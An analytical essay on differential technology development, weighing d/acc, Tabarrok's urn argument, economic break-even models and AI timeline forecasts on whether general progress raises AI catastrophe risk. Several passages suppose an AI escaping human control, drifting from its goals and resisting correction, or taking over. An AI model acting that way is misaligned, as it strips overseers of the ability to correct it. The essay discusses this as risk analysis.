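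Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes an early attempt to favour defence over attack. The Mohists, a school of thought in China's Warring States period, tried to persuade rulers not to attack other states, developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare, and helped besieged cities. They hoped to make wars of conquest impractical. The state of Qin nevertheless conquered its last rival in 221 BC, so better defences either didn't spread widely enough or didn't keep pace with the attackers.

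Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a more optimistic name, "d/acc", in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The name is short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin was responding to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that called for faster technological progress and trusted markets to produce it. Buterin also expected technology to make the future far better, but he didn't think companies seeking profit would choose the right technologies by themselves. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) restated the aim as speeding up technology while favouring technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them cause harm.

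d/acc puts more emphasis than Bostrom's version on who controls the technology. Mass government surveillance could be good at stopping attacks, but Buterin would not count it as a success. He prefers defences that many people can use without trusting a central authority. In February 2026 he applied the same idea to AI, and Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) quotes him as rejecting "undifferentiated acceleration".

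By November he supported slowing AI directly, in response to a movement against data centres. Voters in ten American states had by then decided 41 local ballot measures on them. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reports his argument that better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years, or probably sooner, what bigger ones could do in two. So people would lose little by waiting, and could use the time to improve computer security and prepare for biological threats. He also expected a one-year slowdown in AI to delay other science by much less than a year, because many things besides AI hold research back.

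This claim is about relative speed. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a slowdown delayed AI from year 20 to year 21. If he is right, and the slowdown set preparation back by only a fifth of a year, society would have 20.8 years' worth of preparation instead of 20. But safety research may suffer more than the rest of science, because automated researchers now do some of it and need the same computers as AI development. If the slowdown set safety research back by a full year, the delay would gain nothing.

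### Favouring every technology except AI

Buterin favours most new technology but wants AI to go more slowly. The word "technology" covers ploughs, glucose monitors, computer viruses and nerve gas, so approving of most of it is little reason to approve of any one item. Governments have banned chemical weapons, and the ban hasn't held back medicine or farming. Some people who believe AI will probably turn out well also think a 10% chance of catastrophe is far too high for something that may be irreversible.

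One objection is that advanced AI has no track record because it doesn't exist yet, so people should judge it by the record of technology in general, which is good. That record includes more examples, but most of them are weak evidence about a system that could act against its makers. Similarly, a physicist in 1940 could have learned very little about the atomic bomb from the average safety of inventions such as the zip and the washing machine.

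The case for delaying AI weakens as the delay gets longer, however. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that countries probably could not coordinate well enough to delay AI, advanced nanotechnology and synthetic biology together. It concludes that delaying only AI by another year might still reduce the total risk, because AI is probably the most dangerous of the three. But delaying AI for centuries would probably be a mistake, because each further year of safety research would achieve less, while another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, could arrive without a safe AI to help control it.

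Favouring other technologies also works only if they do little to speed up AI. In the last row of the table, other progress speeds up preparation by 2% and AI by 1%, leaving society slightly better prepared. If it sped up AI by 3% instead, society would be worse prepared, even though nobody had intended to help AI. Vaccine research is therefore a safer choice than chip research, which does more to speed up AI.

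Some effective altruists suggest that people choosing a project imagine that technological progress is neutral on average, then ask whether their project would still do good. A better method of settling international disputes probably would, but a slightly faster delivery service would do good only if growth itself were good.

### Can anyone choose the right technologies?

This argument assumes that people can tell which technologies will reduce risk. Early nuclear physicists might have guessed that their work could produce large explosions, but they couldn't foresee an arsenal able to destroy cities. A technology that reduces risk may also depend on a dangerous one. Researchers often need a pathogen to develop a vaccine, and cheaper ways of making vaccines can also make pathogens cheaper to produce. Delaying a dangerous technology may therefore delay its remedy too.

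Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress, used such difficulties to defend fast and open progress in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or a mixture of good and bad, but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. His best-known example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. He thought surviving a black ball might require a world government able to watch everyone, though he did not claim this would be desirable overall.

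Tabarrok answers that one technology can change how dangerous another is. Bioterrorism is less dangerous in a society with cheap, effective vaccines or good protective equipment. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, drawing several balls at once makes it less likely that a black ball comes out before its antidote. Suppose ten balls include one black ball and its antidote. If people draw them one at a time in random order, the black ball comes first half the time. If they draw five at a time, the two often come out together, and the black ball comes first only 28% of the time. Like Karnofsky, Tabarrok adds that faster progress shortens the wait for a later remedy.

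This is a good argument about dangers that leave time to respond. A vaccine that arrives several months into a pandemic can still save most people. But if an AI system escapes human control and can stop people from regaining it, a safety method discovered the following year is useless. A reader of Buterin's first d/acc essay raised the same problem with his examples of successful defence. Smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer had all existed for years before people dealt with them.

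Figures in Tabarrok's appendix also show how little humanity's past survival can prove about much faster invention. He estimates that humanity has made at least 220 million inventions, and perhaps a billion, without disaster. If the total is a billion and every 100,000 inventions carried a 0.007% chance of catastrophe, humanity would have had about a 50% chance of surviving this long. He thinks present growth might imply three billion inventions a year by 2200. With the same risk per invention, humanity would have only about a 12% chance of surviving that year, though he doesn't predict this.

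*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that faster science could also help by changing the mix of capabilities that society has. In its simple model, small groups reach new capabilities some years after large organisations. If small groups are 20 years behind, large organisations have about 1.5 times their capabilities when science advances by 2% a year, and about 2.2 times when it advances by 4%. Faster science therefore helps the defenders, provided the attackers are small groups and the defenders are large organisations.

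AI could remove much of this advantage by giving small groups access to newer capabilities. If it gave them half of what they lacked, the two ratios would fall to about 1.2 and 1.4. If it gave them nine tenths, both would be close to one, and the speed of science would hardly matter. The model is also of little use for assessing an AI catastrophe that begins inside one of the large organisations.

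### Who would do the steering?

Tabarrok's main objection to steering is that governments may struggle to identify a dangerous technology and restrict it without also restricting the technologies that protect against it. Laser enrichment of uranium, for example, can provide fuel for power stations or material for bombs. If an international body banned it, companies such as GE and Hitachi would obey and North Korea probably wouldn't, so the ban could leave mostly the dangerous uses. AI is especially difficult because safety researchers need to understand how capable systems work, and the companies building those systems need ways to control them. A badly designed rule could slow safety research as much as it slowed AI development.

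He also doubts that a government with enough power to steer all technology would use it to protect humanity. States carried out some of the worst mass killings in history, and any group that wanted to rule would want to control a world government. That government would itself have reasons to develop dangerous weapons and AI, so that nobody could challenge it. He thinks most governments would be more likely to promote military AI or protect large technology companies than to slow AI for everyone's benefit.

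The objection is strong against Bostrom's surveillance state but weaker against ordinary policy. Governments already choose which research to fund, and funding the wrong research usually does less damage than a mistaken ban. Tabarrok prefers speeding up beneficial technologies to banning harmful ones, supports philanthropists who pay for AI safety research, and accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons. He therefore disagrees with Sandbrink and colleagues mostly about whether governments should also delay harmful technologies.

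Buterin distrusts concentrated power. According to Unchained, he complained that too many plans to save the world rely on giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. In December 2026 he criticised what he called Plan C on these grounds. Under that plan, safety-minded AI laboratories would get ahead of less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. He thought this could make the laboratories distrust one another, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). He wanted more people to have defensive tools and openly downloadable AI models. But those models also give attackers more capable tools, so his preference for spreading power can conflict with his preference for defence.

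Steering without a central authority has a different weakness, because it depends on volunteers. A forum post, *reply to vitalik on d acc*, argues that the approach needs builders to choose only technologies that meet its criteria, and a culture that rewards them for doing so, perhaps until 2200 or later. Religions and markets have lasted that long, but the post doubts that a shared culture would be enough when people have incentives to build something else. AI companies already have such incentives, and when a programmer turns down a job on principle, someone else usually takes it.

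## Whether any level of AI danger would make general progress harmful

If neither governments nor volunteers can reliably choose which technologies come first, people may have to choose between more and less progress of every kind. Buhler claimed in his 2024 post that there must be some level of harm from AI beyond which less progress would be better.

A commenter replied that no such level has to exist. If everyone agreed not to research AI and could enforce the agreement, the commenter argued, the risk of an AI catastrophe would stay at zero however far other technology advanced. The commenter thought a few minutes' reflection would turn up other reasonable models of the world with no such level. Buhler conceded the point and said his claim assumes that some AI research is going on and that general progress goes together with AI progress, which he still considered very likely. He added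 that the claim might also rest on assumptions he hadn't noticed.

### A formula for the threshold

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, helps to find the missing assumption. Let g be the amount of general progress, W(g) its benefits apart from any effect on AI risk, p(g) the chance of an AI catastrophe, and L the loss if one happens. The value of the outcome is then

V = W(g) − p(g) × L

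One more unit of progress changes the benefits by W′ and the chance of catastrophe by p′. It does more good than harm as long as W′ is larger than p′ × L. If p′ is positive, the two are equal when the loss is

L* = W′ / p′

Suppose a unit of progress brings a benefit of 1 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, so p′ is 0.0005 and the threshold L* is 2,000. If the loss from a catastrophe would be 1,500, the expected loss from another unit of progress is 0.75, which is less than the benefit, so the progress is worth having. If the loss would be 5,000, the expected loss is 2.5 and progress is harmful on balance.

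Now suppose that a unit of progress lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points instead, so that p′ is −0.0005. No loss is then large enough to make progress harmful, because a unit of progress is worth 1 + 0.0005 × L, which is always positive. A larger loss strengthens the case for general progress, since the value of a unit rises from 2 when L is 2,000 to 6 when L is 10,000.

Buhler's two stated conditions are therefore not enough. Even if AI research is under way and general progress speeds it up, the same progress could help people control AI enough to outweigh the added danger. He also needs p′ to be positive after adding up every effect of progress on AI risk.

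Whether general progress is harmful depends on how it changes the risk of an AI catastrophe, not just on how high that risk is. A 40% risk is no reason to slow general progress if progress leaves it at 40%, while a 2% risk might be a reason if every advance raises it.

### Worlds without a threshold

Under the commenter's enforced ban, p and p′ are both zero, but they stay at zero only if enforcement keeps up with technology. If general progress helps violators more than it helps inspectors, p′ becomes positive and a threshold reappears.

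AI might also advance at a pace that other progress doesn't affect. In that case, p′ would be zero even if the chance of catastrophe were high. The danger would make progress less valuable, because people enjoy its benefits only if they survive. A 50% chance of catastrophe would halve the expected benefits but not make them negative. Other progress probably has some effect on AI's pace, since AI uses chips, power and money from the rest of the economy, but a weak effect would make the threshold L* very high. If p′ were 0.000005, a hundredth of the figure in the example, L* would be 200,000.

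The remaining possibility is that progress improves coordination faster than it adds to the danger. Suppose each unit of progress adds 0.03 percentage points to the risk by speeding up AI, and removes 0.08 points by making people more likely to agree on restraint and keep to it. Each unit then lowers the risk by 0.05 points, as in the second example. It is doubtful that real progress improves coordination this much, since growing wealth had little to do with the AI companies' change of position in 2026. But someone who believes it does should want more general progress if they learn that AI is more dangerous than they thought.

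### Able to build it, unable to refrain

The commenter also suggested that humanity may be at a stage where it is clever enough to make destructive AI but not yet able to coordinate to avoid building it. The risk would then rise as more people become able to build such a system and fall as society learns to refrain. This resembles the existential risk Kuznets curve, except that the risk later falls because of better coordination rather than greater wealth.

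In the invented example below, building a dangerous AI always causes a catastrophe. The risk in each decade is the chance that someone can build one, multiplied by the chance that society then does not refrain from building it.

| Level of general progress | Someone can build it | Society fails to refrain | Risk per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| 3 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
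| 4 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 100% | 2% | 2% |

For a society at level 2, advancing one level raises the risk from 16% to 20%, but advancing two levels lowers it to 10% and advancing three lowers it to 2%. Buhler's threshold therefore exists only for the one-level advance.

A real society can't skip the levels in between, so the risk it faces on the way also matters. If the society stays at level 2 for five decades, it has a 42% chance of surviving them. If it instead moves up one level each decade until it reaches level 5, its chance is 58%. If it moves up to level 3 after the first decade and stops there, near the top of the hump, its chance is only 34%.

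A society at level 1, by contrast, has a 77% chance of surviving five decades if it stays there and a 56% chance if it climbs one level each decade. Level 5 carries less risk than level 1, so climbing eventually becomes the safer choice, but that takes about 150 years. The hump is therefore an argument for progress mainly for a society already well up the slope, and nobody knows where the world is on such a curve.

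The hump also complicates decisions about small contributions, such as funding better batteries. Such a contribution gets society past the dangerous levels slightly sooner if society is going to reach level 5 anyway, but only brings it closer to the most dangerous stopping point if it is likely to get stuck at level 3.

### Thresholds out of reach

The formula can give a threshold that AI could never be dangerous enough to cross. The chance of catastrophe can be written as p = r × s(g), where s is the chance that someone builds advanced AI, which rises with general progress g, and r is the chance that this AI causes a catastrophe once it exists. Because r is a probability, it can't be more than 1, so AI can't cross a threshold that requires a higher r.

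If each unit of progress raises s by 0.0005 and brings benefits worth 1, as before, progress becomes harmful when r is greater than 1 / (0.0005 × L). If L, the loss from a catastrophe, is 1,000, r would have to be more than 2, which is impossible. Even if advanced AI were certain to cause a catastrophe, the expected loss from a unit of progress would be 0.5, half its benefits. If L is 10,000, the threshold for r is 0.2, so general progress is harmful if advanced AI has more than a one in five chance of ending in catastrophe.

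Two people can therefore agree that r is 30% and still disagree about whether progress is harmful, because their values for L may be very far apart. One may count only the people alive today and their children, while the other counts everyone who might live in the next million years.

### Why slowing AI alone may still be better

Suppose L is 3,000, above the threshold of 2,000 in the first example. Giving up a unit of general progress then loses benefits worth 1 and avoids an average loss of 1.5, a net gain of 0.5. But suppose a limit on training new AI systems would reduce the risk by the same 0.05 percentage points while losing only 0.2 in benefits from AI. Its net gain would be 1.3. Above the threshold, slowing all progress is better than doing nothing, but a limit on AI that reduces the risk equally is better still as long as the lost benefits are worth less than 1.

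A limit on AI may well do less harm than a general slowdown, since it would leave most medicine, energy and farming alone. A general slowdown would also hold back safety research and defences, and would need the cooperation of nearly everyone who invents anything. An AI limit could also make general progress beneficial again. If it weakened the link between other progress and AI so much that p′ fell to 0.0001, the threshold L* would rise to 10,000, and a society with an L of 3,000 would be below it again.

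This depends on being able to separate AI from other technologies. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) discusses a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought technologies were too intertwined to separate. He believed that suppressing one harmful technology would in the long run require ending all technological progress, and that any division between useful and harmful subjects would probably break down within a decade. Clancy replies that even several years of favouring some technologies over others could be quite valuable if transformative AI might come soon.

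Some supporters of progress object on political grounds. They think the public is either for progress or against it as a whole, so a narrow exception for AI would turn into hostility towards technology in general. If they are right, the limit on AI does harm that is easy to overlook, and anyone comparing the limit with a general slowdown should add that harm to the 0.2.

### A break-even for science

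Economists have published several calculations of this kind, but none of the three discussed here directly answers Buhler's question. Only Clancy's is about general progress, and the danger in it is biological. He asks whether faster science is good if it also brings forward the day when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. He compares the world as it is with one where science stops for a year, which delays that day by a year. He left AI out partly because large laboratories outside academia drive its progress, which is also a reason to think that more academic science would do little to speed up AI.

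Clancy introduces the calculation with a parent who can delay science for a year. Without the delay, the child and the grandchild each face one more year of the new danger. If that danger kills a fraction d of people each year, the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The year of science also improves the grandchild's life by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The loss equals the gain when d is half the sum of those two figures, or roughly 0.2% a year.

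His full model assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become technology and another 54 to spread to the average person. It also includes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much, perhaps because of AI, that past trends no longer help predict the future. The break-even death rate is then about 0.15% a year, or 0.13% with a more realistic treatment of health. A rate of 0.15% is roughly equivalent to an engineered pandemic killing half of humanity every 320 years.

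To estimate the actual danger, Clancy used a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were specialists. The superforecasters' answers imply an added death rate of 0.0021% a year, and the biosecurity specialists' answers imply 0.0385%. Both rates are well below the break-even, so the benefits of science exceed the harms on either estimate, although the second is based on only 14 specialists.

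The possibility of extinction makes the result much less clear, because science could destroy the whole future beyond the point where present trends stop applying. Clancy calculated how valuable that future would have to be, in years of the present world population's well-being, before pausing science became the better choice.

| Yearly extinction risk | Break-even with simple health model | Break-even with realistic health model |
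|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: 0.00016% | 90,964 years | 18,967 years |
| Specialists: 0.02286% | 472 years | 95 years |

These thresholds are of the same kind as L*, and they differ by a factor of about 200 between the specialists and the superforecasters, even though the two groups had debated the same questions for dozens of hours. Someone who accepts the specialists' forecast and expects humanity to flourish for thousands of years should prefer to pause science. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' forecast.

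He also considers a case in which pausing science comes too late to delay the danger. For example, published papers might already contain the necessary knowledge, and AI progress would eventually make it usable whatever academic scientists do. Faster science is then worth having at any level of danger short of certain death. A higher death rate makes its benefits smaller, because fewer people live to enjoy them, but never makes them negative. The result is the same in the world where AI advances independently of other progress.

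### Two calculations about AI alone

The other two calculations concern how much extinction risk people should accept in return for AI's possible benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. A planner decides how long to run it.

In this model, the planner should continue until the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Americans currently value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, a ratio of roughly 6. If growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, the planner should continue until that ratio reaches 10. How long this takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

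| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the target ratio is only 5. Life is already worth more than that, so the planner should switch the AI off immediately, whatever the value of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

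In a second version, the extinction risk comes all at once when people adopt the AI. With a γ of 2, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption, because extra consumption can add only so much to anyone's well-being. But if the AI also halves the death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk for 10% growth rises to 29%. The increase is so large because, in the model, the years of life gained directly offset the years that extinction could take away.

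Jones doesn't address general progress, but his equations suggest that it can make a society less willing to accept the risk from AI, provided someone like the planner can refuse it. With a γ of 2, the value of a year of life reaches ten times consumption once people are 57% richer. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would make them that rich in about 23 years, and the planner would then refuse to run the AI at all, even at a yearly risk of 1%. Medical progress would have a similar effect. If ordinary medicine had already halved the death rate and AI could reduce it no further, the one-time risk worth taking for 10% growth would be about 4% instead of 29%.

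Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compare a world growing by 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over the important decisions and growth rises to between 5% and 40%. In the second world, everyone dies immediately if the AI's goals are wrong. With growth of 30%, a discount rate of 3% and a γ of 1.5, their planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. (They write 0.0028% in the text, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028.) The limit is 45% if γ is 1 and about 0.001% if γ is 2.

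At a γ of 2, this limit is thousands of times lower than the one Jones found. In both models, the well-being that consumption can provide has a maximum when γ is above 1, and most of the difference between the limits comes from how close people already are to it. In Jones's model, people today have about 86% of the maximum. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that people now consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive, which puts them within a few thousandths of a percent of the maximum, so AI could add almost nothing. If people consumed 100 times what they need, the limit from the same equations with a γ of 1.5 would be about 6% instead of 0.28%.

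Growiec and Prettner also separate the ways AI could lead to extinction. Even if an AI has good goals when it takes over, it may later drift away from them and resist correction. If the chance of bad goals at the start is 10%, and an AI that starts well has a 10% chance of going wrong later, the total risk is 19%. This total corresponds to r in the earlier example, where the threshold for a loss of 10,000 was 20%. General progress would mainly affect whether such an AI arrives at all, which is the other part of the calculation.

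Actual decisions about AI may not match what either planner would choose. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and company heads will probably make them, and that such people, judging by their public lives, seem unusually willing to accept existential risk. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from growth and so might reasonably accept a gamble that rich people would refuse.

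### What an estimate for AI would need

Neither calculation about AI includes p′, the effect of progress elsewhere on the chance of an AI catastrophe. But Clancy's work allows a rough guess at W′, the benefit of a little more general progress. In the version with realistic health and the superforecasters' risks, his figures imply that one year of the world's science is worth about 0.03 years of the present population's well-being, or 11 days.

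Suppose a year of science also raised the total chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. That year would do more harm than good if a catastrophe would destroy more than about 300 years' worth of present well-being. If it raised the chance by 0.0001 percentage points, the threshold would be about 30,000 years.

The relevant measure is how much progress changes the total chance of catastrophe. In Clancy's model, bringing engineered viruses forward by a year adds a year of danger. But if AI is mainly a transition risk, its earlier arrival raises the total only if people are less prepared for it.

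Nobody has measured how general progress affects the risk of an AI catastrophe, and it could lower that risk. If progress raises the risk, the size of the increase matters a great deal to someone who cares mostly about the next century or two, because the benefits of science could outweigh a small increase. For a longtermist who values the future at a billion years of present well-being, an added risk of one in a billion means an expected loss of one year of well-being, over 30 times the benefit of a year of science. For that person, whether progress is harmful depends almost entirely on whether it raises or lowers the risk.

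## Which effects would arrive before advanced AI does

The same advance in general technology can raise the risk if advanced AI comes soon and lower it if AI comes late, because some effects of the advance take much longer to arrive than others. In an earlier example, each unit of progress added 0.03 percentage points to the risk by speeding up AI and removed 0.08 by helping people agree on restraint. Suppose the first effect takes two years and the second takes 20. A unit of progress then adds 0.03 points to the risk if AI arrives in five years, but removes a net 0.05 points if AI arrives in 30.

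These delays apply only to progress made from now on. Voters who went to good schools in the 1990s can already use what they learned.

### How long each channel takes

Money reaches AI fastest, because a company can spend it on existing chips and buildings. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had turned an old Memphis factory into a large data centre in 122 days. New chip factories take longer. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024.

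Most scientific discoveries take even longer. In Clancy's model, a discovery takes 20 years to become technology, so an average discovery made this year would not reach AI developers until the 2040s. This delay limits both the harm that general progress can do through AI and the good it can do elsewhere.

Schools change an electorate slowly. If a government required everyone who turns 16 from 2027 onwards to stay in school until 18, the first of them would reach voting age in 2029. If adults vote for about 60 years, each year group makes up less than 2% of the electorate, so it would take until about 2058 for half of all voters to have had the extra schooling.

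Extra income also takes decades to add up. If incomes grew by 3% a year instead of 2%, people would be 3% richer than otherwise after three years and 26% richer after 24. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic example, technology grows by 2% a year and the planner starts spending on safety about 25 years from now. If technology grew by 3% a year, it would reach the level it has at that point in about 17 years.

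Governments can agree quickly after a fright. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had a treaty in force against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, though they had been negotiating about tests since 1958. Chemists warned about damage to the ozone layer in 1974, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 13 years later. A treaty against all nuclear tests, which countries began signing in 1996, has still not taken effect. We can learn from these dates how long governments take to reach an agreement, but not how long extra wealth or knowledge takes to make them want one.

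Raising human intelligence through embryo selection takes a generation. A child from an embryo selected in 2027 would be about 22 in 2050, barely old enough to start a research career. Drugs or brain implants for adults could work sooner, but companies have mostly tested implants on people with paralysis, and nobody has shown that they make healthy people more intelligent.

| Channel | Approximate delay | Measured or judged? |
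|---|---|---|
| Money for existing chips and data centres | Months to two years | Judgement, based on a few projects |
| New chip factories | Four to five years | Measured for one factory |
| Turning a discovery into technology | 20 years | Assumption in Clancy's model |
| Longer compulsory schooling | About 30 years to reach half of voters | Calculated from school and voting ages |
| Growth in income | 35 years to double at 2% a year | Calculated |
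| Richer societies paying for safety | 17 to 25 years | Judgement, from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example |
| Treaties, counted from a crisis or warning | One to 13 years, and some never take effect | Measured in past cases |
| Progress making governments more willing to agree | Probably decades | Judgement |
| Embryo selection | 20 to 30 years once the method works | Judgement about the method; the time to grow up is known |

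### Current forecasts

People often compare forecasts from three groups, although the groups ask about different things. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's view on 10 November. Metaculus, an online platform, combines predictions from people who choose to take part, and its figures here date from late October. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May.

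| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers so good that a company would rather use them alone than the best human team without AI | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 | None |
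| Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | November 2030 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists, which the median expert thinks 80% likely |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 | The same |

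A single system must pass all the tests to meet the weaker Metaculus milestone. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* can be resolved by either a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers. The harder milestone includes a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the AI from a person. Metaculus forecasters expect about 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence, which would put superintelligence in early 2030.

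The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates earlier during 2026. In April, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. In August, the project clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

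The November change came mainly from a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In August, even the most aggressive model from Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large below 4%. They published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any error would change the main conclusion.

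Others are less convinced. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to OpenAI's records of real work. Between June and October, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than influential forecasts had implied. METR's estimate is about Anthropic, but Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has released less detail. Both findings could therefore be correct, in which case it matters a great deal which company is more typical.

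Different definitions explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and such AI would pass most of the Institute's test. The Institute's experts gave a 25% chance that AI would pass the test by 2039, assuming it does so this century, or about 20% overall. They answered six months before METR's report. They also expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks on METR's benchmark with 80% success by the end of 2026, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

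Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. One of those leaders, Hassabis, now expects human-level AI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he thought it could be five to ten years away. This record favours the earlier dates, but the forecasters who underestimated recent progress are not necessarily wrong by 20 years about when human-level AI will arrive.

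### Advanced AI in 2029

Suppose advanced AI arrives at the end of 2029, three years from now. Extra investment would reach AI developers by then, but chips from a factory begun today probably wouldn't. If growth rose from 2% to 3% now, people would be about 3% richer than otherwise. One year group would have had the extra schooling, and any child born from an embryo selected today would still be a toddler.

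A treaty could be ready in three years, as the test ban shows. But governments would have to negotiate it with roughly the wealth, knowledge and voters they have now, so new general progress would contribute very little.

Most of the slow effects of general progress reduce risk, so in this case general progress probably does slightly more harm than good to AI safety. The net effect is small because most progress doesn't affect AI within three years either.

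### Advanced AI in 2050

If AI instead arrives at the end of 2050, 22 year groups would have had the extra schooling, and they would make up more than a third of voters. Based on the estimate from school reforms, two more years of school add about four points to a person's test score, so the average voter's score would rise by about a point and a half. Even that is too high, because many pupils would have stayed in school anyway.

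Faster growth would make a larger difference. People would be 26% richer, and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example the planner would start paying for safety several years before AI arrives instead of around the time it arrives. Governments would have time to negotiate a treaty, catch someone breaking it and strengthen it. Embryo selection would still come almost too late, unless researchers found a method that worked on adults.

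AI developers would also have 24 years to benefit from new factories and discoveries. If general progress made AI development 5% faster, AI would arrive after slightly less than 23 years, and every slow channel would have about a year less to take effect. General progress can therefore reduce the risk if AI arrives late, but only if the slow benefits are larger than the help to AI.

### What a pause would change

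A long pause in AI could turn the 2029 case into something like the 2050 case, so the value of general progress today depends partly on how likely such a pause is. In the example at the start of this section, a unit of progress adds 0.03 points to the risk if there is no pause, and removes 0.05 points if a pause lasts long enough for the slow effect to arrive. A unit of progress therefore lowers the risk on average if the chance of a pause that long is above three in eight.

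The pause would have to be long. If people delayed superintelligence until 2040, as the AI Futures Project has proposed, a fifth of voters would by then have had the extra schooling, and faster growth would have made people about 15% richer. Even with that growth, the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example would not yet have started paying for safety. A delay of weeks, like Anthropic's in November, is too short for these effects to matter.

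If advanced AI is only a few years away, the slower effects of technological progress would also come too late to bring about the pause that would give them time to work. Today's governments and companies would have to agree to it. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano predicted in November that progress would be very rapid, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

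Forecasts that don't rule out a pause already include some chance of one. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute dates could therefore be later than the AI Futures Project's partly because some forecasters expect governments or companies to slow AI down. Adding ten years to one of those later dates to account for a pause counts part of the delay twice.

### Could AI speed up the slow channels?

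All these delays are based on people carrying out research, teaching and negotiation at roughly today's speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They write that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once AI does about as much thinking as people do, total research effort would grow at roughly the AI rate.

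They illustrate the problem by squeezing the century after 1925 into ten years. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People and institutions don't speed up with their tools. If they also thought and acted ten times as fast, history would take the same course, only sooner. Instead, it would be like living through the century at its normal speed while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

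MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that such rapid progress would be worse than the usual kind, but their argument suggests that the slow channels would fall further behind technology. During the two years it might take to negotiate a treaty, 20 years' worth of new technology could arrive. Progress would also be uneven, because AI can speed up mathematics and computer science more than work that needs long experiments. Inc. Russia describes the same bottleneck in November's AI-assisted research. It reports that a mathematician at Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, written with Claude, and that technical checks succeeded within a week. But mathematicians still have to understand the result, and experiments in physics, chemistry and biology take as long as before.

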